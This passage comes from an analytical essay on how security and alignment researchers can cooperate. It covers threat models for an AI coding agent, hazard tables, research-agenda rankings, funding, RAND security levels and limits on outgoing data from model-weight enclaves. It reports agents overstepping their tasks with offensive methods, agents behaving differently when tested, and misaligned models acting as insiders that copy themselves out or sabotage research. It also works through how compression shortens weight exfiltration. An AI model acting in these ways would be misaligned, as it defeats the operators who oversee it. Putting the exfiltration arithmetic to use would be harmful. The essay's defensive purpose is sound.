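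Estimating the probability of failure is a more serious problem. Khlaaf concedes that this is an open problem for AI, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Past frequency is even less useful if an agent actively looks for a way to cause the failure. Khlaaf also wants every assessment to specify the conditions in which the system should operate, and an agent that escapes its test environment is no longer operating in those conditions. The safety assessment is still a good framework for joint work, but the team needs worst-case reasoning from security for any cause that adapts.

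### Cooperating without full agreement

Researchers often work together for years without agreeing on definitions. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed how in a 1989 study of a zoology museum at Berkeley, where professional biologists relied on amateur collectors and trappers. The groups had different reasons for taking part, but they shared specimens, maps and standard forms. A trapper with no interest in evolution could fill in a form that a biologist could use, and the biologist didn't need to care why the trapper had gone out. Star and Griesemer called these shared things boundary objects, meaning things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise.

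Their study suggests that security and alignment researchers should design a shared form before they attempt a shared theory. A threat model could serve as that form if it leaves the right details open. The team can leave open why an agent misbehaves, but it has to specify which servers the agent can reach.

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, used the term "trading zone" for places where groups exchange work while disagreeing about what it means. Traders without a common language develop a pidgin, and Galison argued in *Image and Logic* (1997) that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers did something similar. Physicists and engineers who built radar at MIT during the Second World War learned to express theoretical results as the kinds of electrical circuits that engineers already knew. A new project can follow this approach by starting with an exchange that both sides want, such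 as server logs in return for model test results, and agreeing only on the terms needed for that exchange. For that project alone, "unrequested action" might mean anything an agent does that its task didn't require and no person asked for.

Some people also need to learn to talk like the other group. In 2002, Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a specialism fluently without being able to practise it. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. In one test, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and most of the specialists who read the answers couldn't tell which were his. He acquired this ability through long conversation, so a glossary is a poor substitute for having a few alignment researchers sit with a security team for months.

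All three ideas come mainly from close studies of collaborations that worked. These studies show how people managed to cooperate, but not that a team that copies the method will succeed.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence from a study of 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, although it does not cover security. They distinguish bridges between communities, between worldviews and between research problems, and their proposals address only the last. Of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields, 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against adversaries, although about 12 would have done so at the disengaged papers' rate of about 20%. Work connecting safety and ethics has so far left out the technical problems that matter most to security.

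The count of 59 is less certain than it looks because the researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with those of the language model that scored the papers. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores. This uncertainty would hardly explain a count of zero where 12 were likely.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a tempting kind of false cooperation, in which one group handles fairness, another handles alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact. A threat model could fail in the same way if security staff covered only hackers and alignment researchers covered only the model.

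### Writing the threat model together

Suppose a company gives an AI coding agent access to its servers. The agent writes code, runs tests and prepares software updates, and an employee approves each update before customers receive it.

The team begins by listing its assets, meaning whatever it has to protect. Security staff will list the source code, passwords, customer data and the system that sends out updates. Alignment researchers should add the agent's standing instructions, any data that will train its successor, and the record of the agent's actions. Anyone who changes these can alter the agent's later behaviour or hide its earlier behaviour. The team should also draw the boundary of the system at this stage, because the results of applying Qi and colleagues' definitions depend on where that boundary lies.

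The team should next list the actors, including the usual hackers, criminals, states and disloyal employees, as well as other AI systems. Gekker and colleagues add that an employee might act through an agent to gain reach or deniability. A joint threat model also needs an entry for an agent that nobody is directing, even if the agent seems well behaved. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents with harmless tasks turned to offensive methods when they met an obstacle, and say that instructions to be creative and complete the task could be enough to cause this. The entry should cover both an overzealous agent and one with a hidden goal, because they may do the same things on a server even though they need different fixes.

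The team then records each actor's capabilities, which combine reach and skill. Reach depends on permissions, which security staff can list exactly. Alignment researchers have to measure the agent's skill by testing the model. According to Gekker and colleagues, agents work at machine speed, can coordinate with copies of themselves and can make thousands of attempts in parallel, but they can't plug in a USB device or read a password in a notebook without human help. Every entry on skill should carry a date and the model's version, because an update might make an agent a much better hacker overnight, which rarely happens with a human employee.

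The team should next write down its assumptions, including two that usually go unstated. Security staff tend to assume that a program does what its code says unless someone has tampered with it, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code. Alignment researchers tend to assume that the network is set up as the diagram shows. The list should also include more specific assumptions, such as that employees read the updates they approve and that the agent behaves at work as it did in testing. A named person should check each assumption.

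Finally, the team decides what evidence would change the threat model, preferably before anything goes wrong. For example, the company could write down that it will treat its own agent as the likely actor if firewall alerts coincide with the agent's tool use, as they did in the ROME case.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent completes n runs without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 0.1%, or about ten incidents a week for an agent that does 10,000 tasks a week. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, which no security researcher would assume about a human spy.

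Gekker and colleagues recommend starting from a common base, adding extensions for particular settings, and revising regularly as models improve. For this company, a new model version or a new permission would be an obvious time to review the document.

### The same agent as a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. The company first lists losses it can't accept, such as a customer outage, a leak of customer data or damage to someone else's systems. It then looks for states of its own system that could lead to those losses and asks how each could come about, whether or not anyone intended it.

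| Hazard | Possible cause without intent | Possible cause with an actor | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked code reaches customers | The agent takes approval of one update to cover the next | An outsider influences what the agent writes | The system sends out only the exact version an employee approved |
| The agent keeps access it no longer needs | Nobody withdraws the access after a task | Whoever influences the agent gains the access too | Access expires when the task ends |
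| The record of the agent's actions has gaps | A disk fills up | An intruder or the agent removes entries | The agent cannot alter the record, and work stops when recording stops |
| Employees approve updates without reading them | The agent produces more than they can read | An actor relies on their inattention | Each reviewer has a daily limit |

In Khlaaf's template, the team rates each hazard's severity, from minor to catastrophic, and its frequency, from improbable to frequent. The team then adds safeguards and rates the hazard again, repeating this until the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may be able to use its own records to estimate the frequency of the unintended causes. For causes that involve an actor, it should return to the threat model. If an actor in the model has the access and skill to cause a hazard, the team should plan as if that will happen.

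The clearest benefit of the hazard analysis is that it identifies the risk of an inattentive reviewer. A threat model would probably list human approval as a defence, but that defence can fail without being attacked. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who must approve a growing number of requests will tire and start to rubber-stamp them. Working backwards from losses also brings in parties who play no part in any attack, such as a hospital that depends on the company's software.

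The threat model also covers combinations of hazards. Permission to read customer records and permission to contact outside services may each seem minor and have caused no trouble for years, but an actor who wants the records will look for a way to combine the two permissions. An analyst who judges each row of the hazard table separately, by how often that hazard has occurred, could easily miss the pair.

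A small company that doesn't want to maintain two documents could keep only the table and use the list of actors to fill in the third column. It would then need a separate check for combinations.

### Does "security" leave some harms out?

A threat model alone does not naturally cover harms that nobody intends. Critics raised a similar objection when governments began dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

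The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. A model that wrongly rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group, for example, harms them without any attacker. The AI Now Institute raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It took the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign of growing military interest in advanced models, which have security weaknesses of their own.

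Defenders of the change said it made little difference. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

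That answer is good on misaligned agents, because Kyle said plainly that the country must not ignore such risks, but it is less convincing on bias. It depends on whether the other programmes have enough staff and access to advanced models, and the letter doesn't cover either. A company that renames its safety team could face the same question on a smaller scale. It can check whether anyone still fills in the column for causes that involve no intent.

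The American renaming is a weaker example of safety turning into security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick complained that national security had been used as cover for "censorship and regulations", but also promised that AI systems would remain secure, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found the language somewhat contradictory. The centre's parent agency, NIST (2025), said it would help industry with testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI.

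By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Security and alignment researchers outside the government probably lose more because the centre stopped publishing than because of either name change.

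## Ranking and paying for joint projects

A team that writes a threat model will usually find more problems than it has the resources to work on. The main attempt to prioritize joint projects is the July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues. It ranks projects separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and only two made the top ten on both lists.

### How the agenda scored projects

Researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited, and used the interviews to help draw up a first list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then met for a workshop, where they proposed more ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Removing duplicates left 68 projects. Seven other experts rated how much effort each one would take, including coordinating the people involved. Finally, two researchers counted existing efforts on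 each problem, leaving out small ones such as student projects.

The agenda combines these figures as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the proposed project itself. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the raters' guide. One 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s.

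Suppose ten people rate a project, and seven give it a 4 and three a 5. Its average importance is (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) / 10 = 37. If its effort score is 3 and one other group is already working on the problem, its cost-effectiveness is 37 / (3 × 2), or about 6.2. If two of the three people who gave a 5 had given a 4, the average importance would be 19 and the cost-effectiveness about 3.2. Both nearly halve, although the plain average of the ratings only falls from 4.3 to 4.1. The agenda's published scores are all lower than in this example, between 0.02 and 2.29, but a changed vote affects them in the same way.

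The researchers took the top ten projects on each measure, merged three similar ones and added the next in line, which gave them 18 priority areas.

### What ranked high

Several of the high-ranking projects need both security and alignment researchers.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Place on the published lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments sharing threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 2nd for importance |
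| Rules for how AI agents interact with the outside world | 46.00 | 0.03 | 3rd for importance |
| Recommendations for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 | 6th for cost-effectiveness |
| Threat models of AI attacking its host | 29.13 | 0.65 | 5th for cost-effectiveness |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 2nd for cost-effectiveness |
| A common taxonomy | 15.20 | 0.51 | 9th for cost-effectiveness |

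The published cost-effectiveness list leaves out protocols for auditing AI companies, which had the second-highest score, so most items on it rank one place higher than they would by score alone.

Incident sharing looks like the strongest candidate because it merges three projects, and its high ranks for importance and cost-effectiveness come from different ones. It ranks second for importance because of governments sharing intelligence, and sixth for cost-effectiveness because of writing recommendations. The third project, a permanent body such as an ISAC, scored 37.89 for importance but only 0.08 for cost-effectiveness.

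Projects rank high on cost-effectiveness mostly because they are easy or because few others are working on them. Importance varies only about fivefold among the 20 projects with published scores, but the formula's denominator, which combines effort and crowding, varies far more. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a denominator of about 4 for the top-ranked project, a public library of AI security resources, and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing, which protects model weights while a processor is using them. The library ranked first even though its importance score, 8.75, was the lowest of the 20.

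That may suit a small team looking for a first project, but counting existing efforts could work against joint projects in particular. If nine groups of security researchers had already studied attacks by AI agents, the formula would divide a mixed team's score by ten, even if no alignment researcher had taken part.

### How far to trust the ranking

The published averages are precise enough to show how few votes decided some places in the ranking. Participants could skip projects, and if they gave whole-number ratings, the highest importance score, 46.89 for a national strategy to deter the theft of AI systems, can only have come from nine people, who gave four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of the people who gave a 5 had given a 4, the average would have been 36.89, and the strategy would have come seventh among the unmerged projects.

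Eight raters scored the project on threat models of AI attacking its host, and two gave it a 5. If only one had, the project's cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.40, the lowest of the ten areas on the published list.

There is a decent argument for the stretched scale, since some projects may be worth ten times as much as others and a plain average of ratings from 1 to 5 would hide that. But it needs many more raters, because one enthusiast can move a project several places. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that they relied on small groups recruited largely through professional networks.

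It is also unclear whether the ranking represents both communities. The agenda lists eight of the 14 participants as having expertise in cybersecurity and AI, three in AI policy and national security, and three in both areas. An alignment researcher could be in any of these groups or in none. All seven people who rated effort had experience in AI and cybersecurity. One author works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and two of the ten most important projects were labeled "AI Control". So ideas from alignment research reached the list, but the results don't show whether alignment and security researchers would rank the projects differently.

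Some of the authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Two are founders of Irregular and own part of the company, which sells red-teaming, model evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments. The agenda recommends more of all three, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The agenda discloses all of this prominently. RAND gave the full disclosure to reviewers with no financial stake and asked them whether the method could favour the companies involved and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

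The review is a real safeguard, but RAND was checking a paper that its own staff had helped write, and reviewers couldn't add the votes of people who weren't invited. The importance scores also give some reassurance, because the workshop gave red-teaming specifications a fairly low 18. They ranked high because of the effort ratings and the count of existing efforts. Deciding which efforts were large enough to count took judgment, and the methods appendix doesn't include the counts or the effort scale. Publishing them would let others check the most important part of the calculation.

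Comparisons with other surveys help a little. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts about the importance and tractability of 105 research areas in AI safety and security. According to its abstract, the promising areas included tests of models' cyber abilities and capacity for deception, and better oversight of agents. This fits the agenda's interest in controlling what agents can do.

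Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) is weaker confirmation because RAND and Palo Alto Networks helped convene the meeting behind it, and two of the people who wrote the agenda, Nichols and Nevo, also wrote that report. The US National Academies could provide a more independent comparison. Their *Securing AI Systems* (2026) describes a two-day meeting they held in April 2026 to inform a research agenda.

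For now, the agenda is more useful as a list of candidates than as a ranking. An organiser could ask their own panel to rate the 18 areas, then note each rater's field and recalculate the results with each rater left out in turn. An area that stays near the top for both security and alignment researchers would be a fairly safe choice.

### Why companies underinvest

A company that pays for better security receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents expected losses of $4 million to the company and $20 million to everyone else. Society as a whole would gain $14 million a year, but the company would lose $6 million. Gekker and colleagues argue that protection against hostile states has this problem, since each extra layer costs much more than the last and most of the benefit goes to the public. Competition makes the problem worse if a company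 expects its rivals to spend the money on better models instead.

Companies pay for security that their customers ask for. According to the agenda, confidential computing is becoming a selling point because it can assure customers that the AI provider's staff cannot read their data. Customers have less reason to pay extra for research into whether an agent might attack its host, especially if the results would help every AI company equally.

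Governments could share the costs, promise to buy from companies that meet a security standard, or hold every company to the same minimum standard so that none loses out by complying. The last option uses the least public money, but it only works for safeguards that already exist, so joint research on new ones would still need a funder.

### Who pays now

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) gives the best account of who funds this work, drawing on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries. It describes the overlap between AI and cybersecurity as "a near-empty space" between two groups of funders. Philanthropists have paid for much of AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had made about $330 million in grants by 2023. Governments and industry pay for most technical cybersecurity research. The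 largest philanthropic programme in cybersecurity, the Hewlett Foundation's $160 million Cyber Initiative, ended in 2023.

In July 2026, Hewlett announced a five-year, $100 million programme. One of its main priorities is protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats. The sum is large for this area, but the programme also covers other subjects.

The white paper also says the world spends about $400 on advancing AI for every philanthropic dollar spent on AI safety and security research. But its footnote compares hundreds of billions of dollars with about $200 million, which would make the ratio at least 1,000 to 1. The $400 figure is best read as a rough indication, and it leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

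Relying on a few donors is risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its research fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and its grantees suddenly lost their funding. Public money is only a partial substitute. Germany and Japan have set up bodies to evaluate AI models, but neither funds outside research. Canada's research council and signals intelligence agency, however, jointly fund publishable work on robust, secure and safe AI, in projects worth several million dollars each.

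The way funders choose projects also puts mixed teams at a disadvantage. The Paris Peace Forum cites a 2016 study by Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, who found that proposals succeed less often the further they reach across disciplines. The disadvantage is smaller where funders don't organise their reviews by discipline. Researchers told the consultation that reviewers called their work too applied for a research grant and too immature for a grant to put it into practice.

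Funding is also slow. One American funder said that the first payment comes, at best, about five months after the call for proposals. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. By the time a team receives its money, newer models may complete tasks twice as long as the models it planned to study could.

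The white paper describes several remedies from other fields. Funders can have reviewers from different disciplines write one joint assessment, or treat sharp disagreement among reviewers as a sign of promise. The Volkswagen Foundation has used a lottery to choose among proposals that passed a quality threshold. No funder appears to have tried these methods for research on AI and cybersecurity. The Forum has an interest in finding a gap because it is seeking members for its own initiative to coordinate funders. But at least the complaint about reviewers is consistent with studies from other fields.

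### Grants open to mixed teams

The clearest recent example is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. It funds teams that build important security software and use AI to prove mathematically that it has the properties they claim. A separate red team then attacks the result, and ARIA offered £2 million to £3 million for this work in the first round. ARIA expects strong teams to combine expertise in security, formal proof and AI, and it runs a platform where applicants can find partners. However, it asks for people who can use AI to write proofs, and they may know little about misaligned models.

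The Alignment Project comes to mixed work from the alignment side. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. The first is close to ordinary security work. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists cryptography, AI monitoring and red-teaming among the subjects on which the fund sought research.

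The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for 60 grants, a success rate of at most 7.5%. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the money. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Smaller grants may suit a pilot project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience as the areas it covered. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites individuals and organisations to propose security technologies for AI-relevant systems.

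| Programme | Size of grants | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI cybersecurity call | £2.5 million to £3.5 million per software team | Rolling, with quarterly reviews |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million; over £27 million in total | Launched in 2025, now closed |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Launched in March 2025 |
| Foresight Institute | Typically $10,000 to over $300,000; $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total | Quarterly; next deadline 31 December 2026 |

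Some larger funds are only for AI safety. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up with more than $10 million, has supported tests of the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

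More money alone may not bring the two communities together. The Paris Peace Forum warns that new funding tends to strengthen the collaborations a field already has. A funder who wants new collaborations could require applicants to have a partner from the other field, and pay for a few months of preparation so that they have time to find one.

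## Dividing the work on each shared threat

Once a mixed team has partners and money, it has to decide who does what, which depends on the threat. Security staff can do most of the work on weight theft, but they need a few numbers that only machine learning staff have. When an agent acts against its host, the two groups have to look at the same evidence from the start. The table gives a rough division of the work. It groups machine learning engineers with alignment researchers because the engineers usually know the size and cost of a company's models.

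| Threat | Security researchers know | Alignment and machine learning researchers know | Where they must meet | Sign of a poor division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | How intruders get in and carry data out | How large the weights are, how far they compress, which models would be dangerous if stolen | The limit on outgoing data | Nobody revises the limit when a smaller version of the model appears |
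| Insiders | How to vet staff, restrict access and notice odd behaviour | How training shapes an agent's conduct, which research needs the weights | Rules on what people and agents can reach | Employees face strict checks while agents inherit their permissions |
| Model-enabled intrusion | How attacks run and where they stall | What a model can do without safeguards, how often the safeguards hold | Estimating how much a model helps a real attacker | A test score or a refusal rate passes for a risk estimate |
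| Agents acting against their host | How to isolate and log a workload | Why a model might leave its task, how it interprets instructions | The set-up of training and tests | Each group assumes the other checked the test environment |

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the common vocabulary for weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 20 in information security, ten others who worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The acknowledgements include two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Experts then judged how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker.

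A security level says which of those attackers a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
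| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them skips almost the whole cost of making a model. It cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for the model to process 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also avoids any safeguard that isn't part of the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security practitioners, points out that Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5. The two differ only in that Fable 5 has more filters, so anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5.

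The two communities can use the security levels to combine their judgments. Alignment researchers can say what a thief could do with a model, security staff can say which thieves they could stop, and a company can decide not to train a certain kind of model until the company's security reaches SL3.

The scale measures attackers by people, time and money, but $10,000 buys far more hacking in late 2026 than it did in 2024 because AI models now do some of the work. A company that reached SL2 two years ago and has changed nothing since may no longer meet that level.

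RAND also left out the ideas behind a model. A later RAND report extends the five levels to these "algorithmic insights", which are harder to contain than weights because they are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Even a company that could protect its weights from every state could lose these insights when an engineer changes jobs.

### Where work on the highest level stands

SL5 is still a plan. The main effort is a non-profit task force founded in March 2025, whose technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data centre firms. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that an AI company could then switch to it within six months of deciding to. The target is ambitious, given Gekker and colleagues' estimate of at least five years. The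 draft starts with what takes longest to put in place, such as secure buildings and chips with the right features.

The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connection. It keeps the weights in "enclaves", separate areas of that network that run only approved and signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other protection still can't get the weights out quickly.

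Several of these rules depend on facts about machine learning. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly, and anything above the data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A company that trains one model across several sites would need to know whether training still works if the sites exchange results by courier, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. A security team needs a machine learning team to answer it, and that team has no reason to try until somebody tells it about the rule.

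The restrictions would hamper alignment research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs access to the weights, so the draft places it in the enclaves, where colleagues must test and sign every piece of code before it runs. A researcher who normally tries twenty small experiments in an afternoon might manage two. If nobody plans for that delay, the company will either learn less about its most dangerous models or keep making exceptions to its own rules. A similar conflict arises over the suggestion to save data by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Alignment researchers often read that reasoning for signs of trouble, so they would need a place inside the enclave to do it.

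Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models "a distinct form of insider threat" but leave specific measures to a later revision, reasoning that defences against states already address much of the threat. The people they thank by name are mostly security executives and engineers, which may help explain why they addressed states first. The defences do overlap for a model that tries to copy itself out, but much less for one that sabotages research from within, because limiting outgoing data does not prevent harm done inside the network.

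In a May 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose through isolation, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It had put little effort into the matching physical security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to close such gaps, which fits Gekker and colleagues' view that companies won't pay for this level of protection on their own.

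### A limit on outgoing data

The data limit is the clearest case of a safeguard that neither group can set alone. Let M be the size of the weights, c the factor by which a thief could compress them, and R the most data that can leave per second. The time needed to take the weights out is

T = M / (c × R)

One terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to transfer. If the weights can be compressed fourfold, it takes 2.9 days. Security staff choose the transfer rate R and usually know the model size M. The compression factor c comes from machine learning research and changes as that research advances.

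Companies already compress models by two to four times to run them more cheaply, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run well immediately and the thief can repair it later with some retraining. Brown and colleagues compressed a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model about sixteenfold, and it lost only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test.

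They also assume that defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, so the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. The table applies this to the one-terabyte example, with an illustrative p of 20%.

| Compression | Time at 1 MB per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Limit that restores 11.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 days | 8% | 1,000 KB per second |
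| 4 times | 2.9 days | 52% | 250 KB per second |
| 16 times | 17 hours | 85% | 62.5 KB per second |

A security team that assumed no compression would estimate a 92% chance of catching the thief. If the thief used only ordinary compression, the actual chance would be 48%. The team would see no sign of the error on the network, because the limit would be working as designed.

How far the largest models could be compressed is less certain. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and don't show that the model still works. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on the knowledge test after roughly tenfold compression, whereas its makers had reported about 70% for the original. The researchers retrained it on much less data than they used for the small model, so a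 thief who used more might do better. For now, a cautious team could plan for 16-fold compression and ask its machine learning colleagues to review the figure every few months.

Compression can also help the defender. The limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic, mainly the model's answers to customers, so compressing those answers allows a lower limit. Language models can already compress ordinary text to about a tenth of its size. If a service needs one megabyte a second for its answers, tenfold compression would allow a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. At that rate, even weights compressed fourfold would take 29 days to send out.

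Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, go further by asking a model for a shorter version of its answer and compressing that, which reduces the text to about 3% of its original size. Another of their methods sends only ten yes-or-no answers from a large model to a small one, which uses them to correct its own work. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and a larger model had got right. But when the small model answered its own questions instead, it did nearly as well on several tests and better on two, so much of the gain came from the small model thinking longer. The first method looks more useful for setting a limit.

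The project is also a good small example of cooperation. Rinberg did the work during an alignment research fellowship, and co-author Keri Warr of Anthropic also contributed to the SL5 draft.

A limit on how fast data can leave a data centre does not protect weights stored elsewhere, such as on a laptop that someone takes home. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI on data centres and weights, said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common.

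### What companies have published about data limits

Anthropic has said the most about limiting the data that can leave the systems holding its model weights. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits, along with more than 100 other security measures. The fuller report calls the limits experimental, whereas most of the other measures follow common practice. Anthropic expected that "over time" a thief would struggle to get the weights out undetected, which implies that this wasn't yet the case. It also reported that setting up the limits helped immediately by forcing it to find out where its data was going.

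The report doesn't give the rate, the size of the models or the compression Anthropic assumed, so an outsider can't do the calculation above. Withholding these figures is reasonable because they would help a thief plan, but an auditor could see them in confidence and publish only whether the resulting time is long enough.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the same default, with a short list of permitted routes. Blocking routes restricts where data can go, but if an intruder gains control of a permitted route, a rate limit can still restrict how much data they send through it. OpenAI's post doesn't describe a rate limit for model weights.

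Outsiders have also questioned how far the published protections reach. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a forum post, cites Anthropic's promise to defend against corporate espionage teams and argues that the weights can only be as safe as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic's report says that hosting partners must apply equivalent controls. The post argues from the published text and gives no evidence of a theft, but it raises a fair question about who checks the partners.

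### Vetting the people with access

In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the indictment, Google hired Ding in 2019, and Ding began copying the trade secrets in 2022. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that Ding seemed to be at work. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, but later checks on travel and outside employment might have found something.

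Thiergart and colleagues propose checks of this kind for AI companies. Every job would fall into one of five tiers, from ordinary office access to direct custody of weights. All employees would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. People in the middle tier would also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. For higher tiers, the company would interview references and require notice of travel, and people in the top tier would face restrictions after leaving. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest.

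According to the draft, private vetting may not be enough for SL5, because a company can't search intelligence files and so might miss someone recruited by a foreign state. The draft suggests that companies might get government help through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. Gekker and colleagues also list vetting for sensitive AI work among the tasks that need public and private coordination.

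Government vetting would harm AI research more than it harms most defence work, because so many AI researchers are foreign. The think tank MacroPolo estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024) that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. US clearances normally require citizenship, so if access to advanced models required a clearance, companies would lose some of their best people or have to keep them away from the most important work. Some of those people would continue that work in other countries. Government control of access would also give officials some influence over who can study advanced models, including researchers who criticise government policy.

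Alignment research would suffer in particular, because it relies on open publication and on people moving between companies, universities and nonprofits. Restrictions on people who leave the top tier would affect some of the researchers whose job changes connected institutions in the co-authorship map of AI safety.

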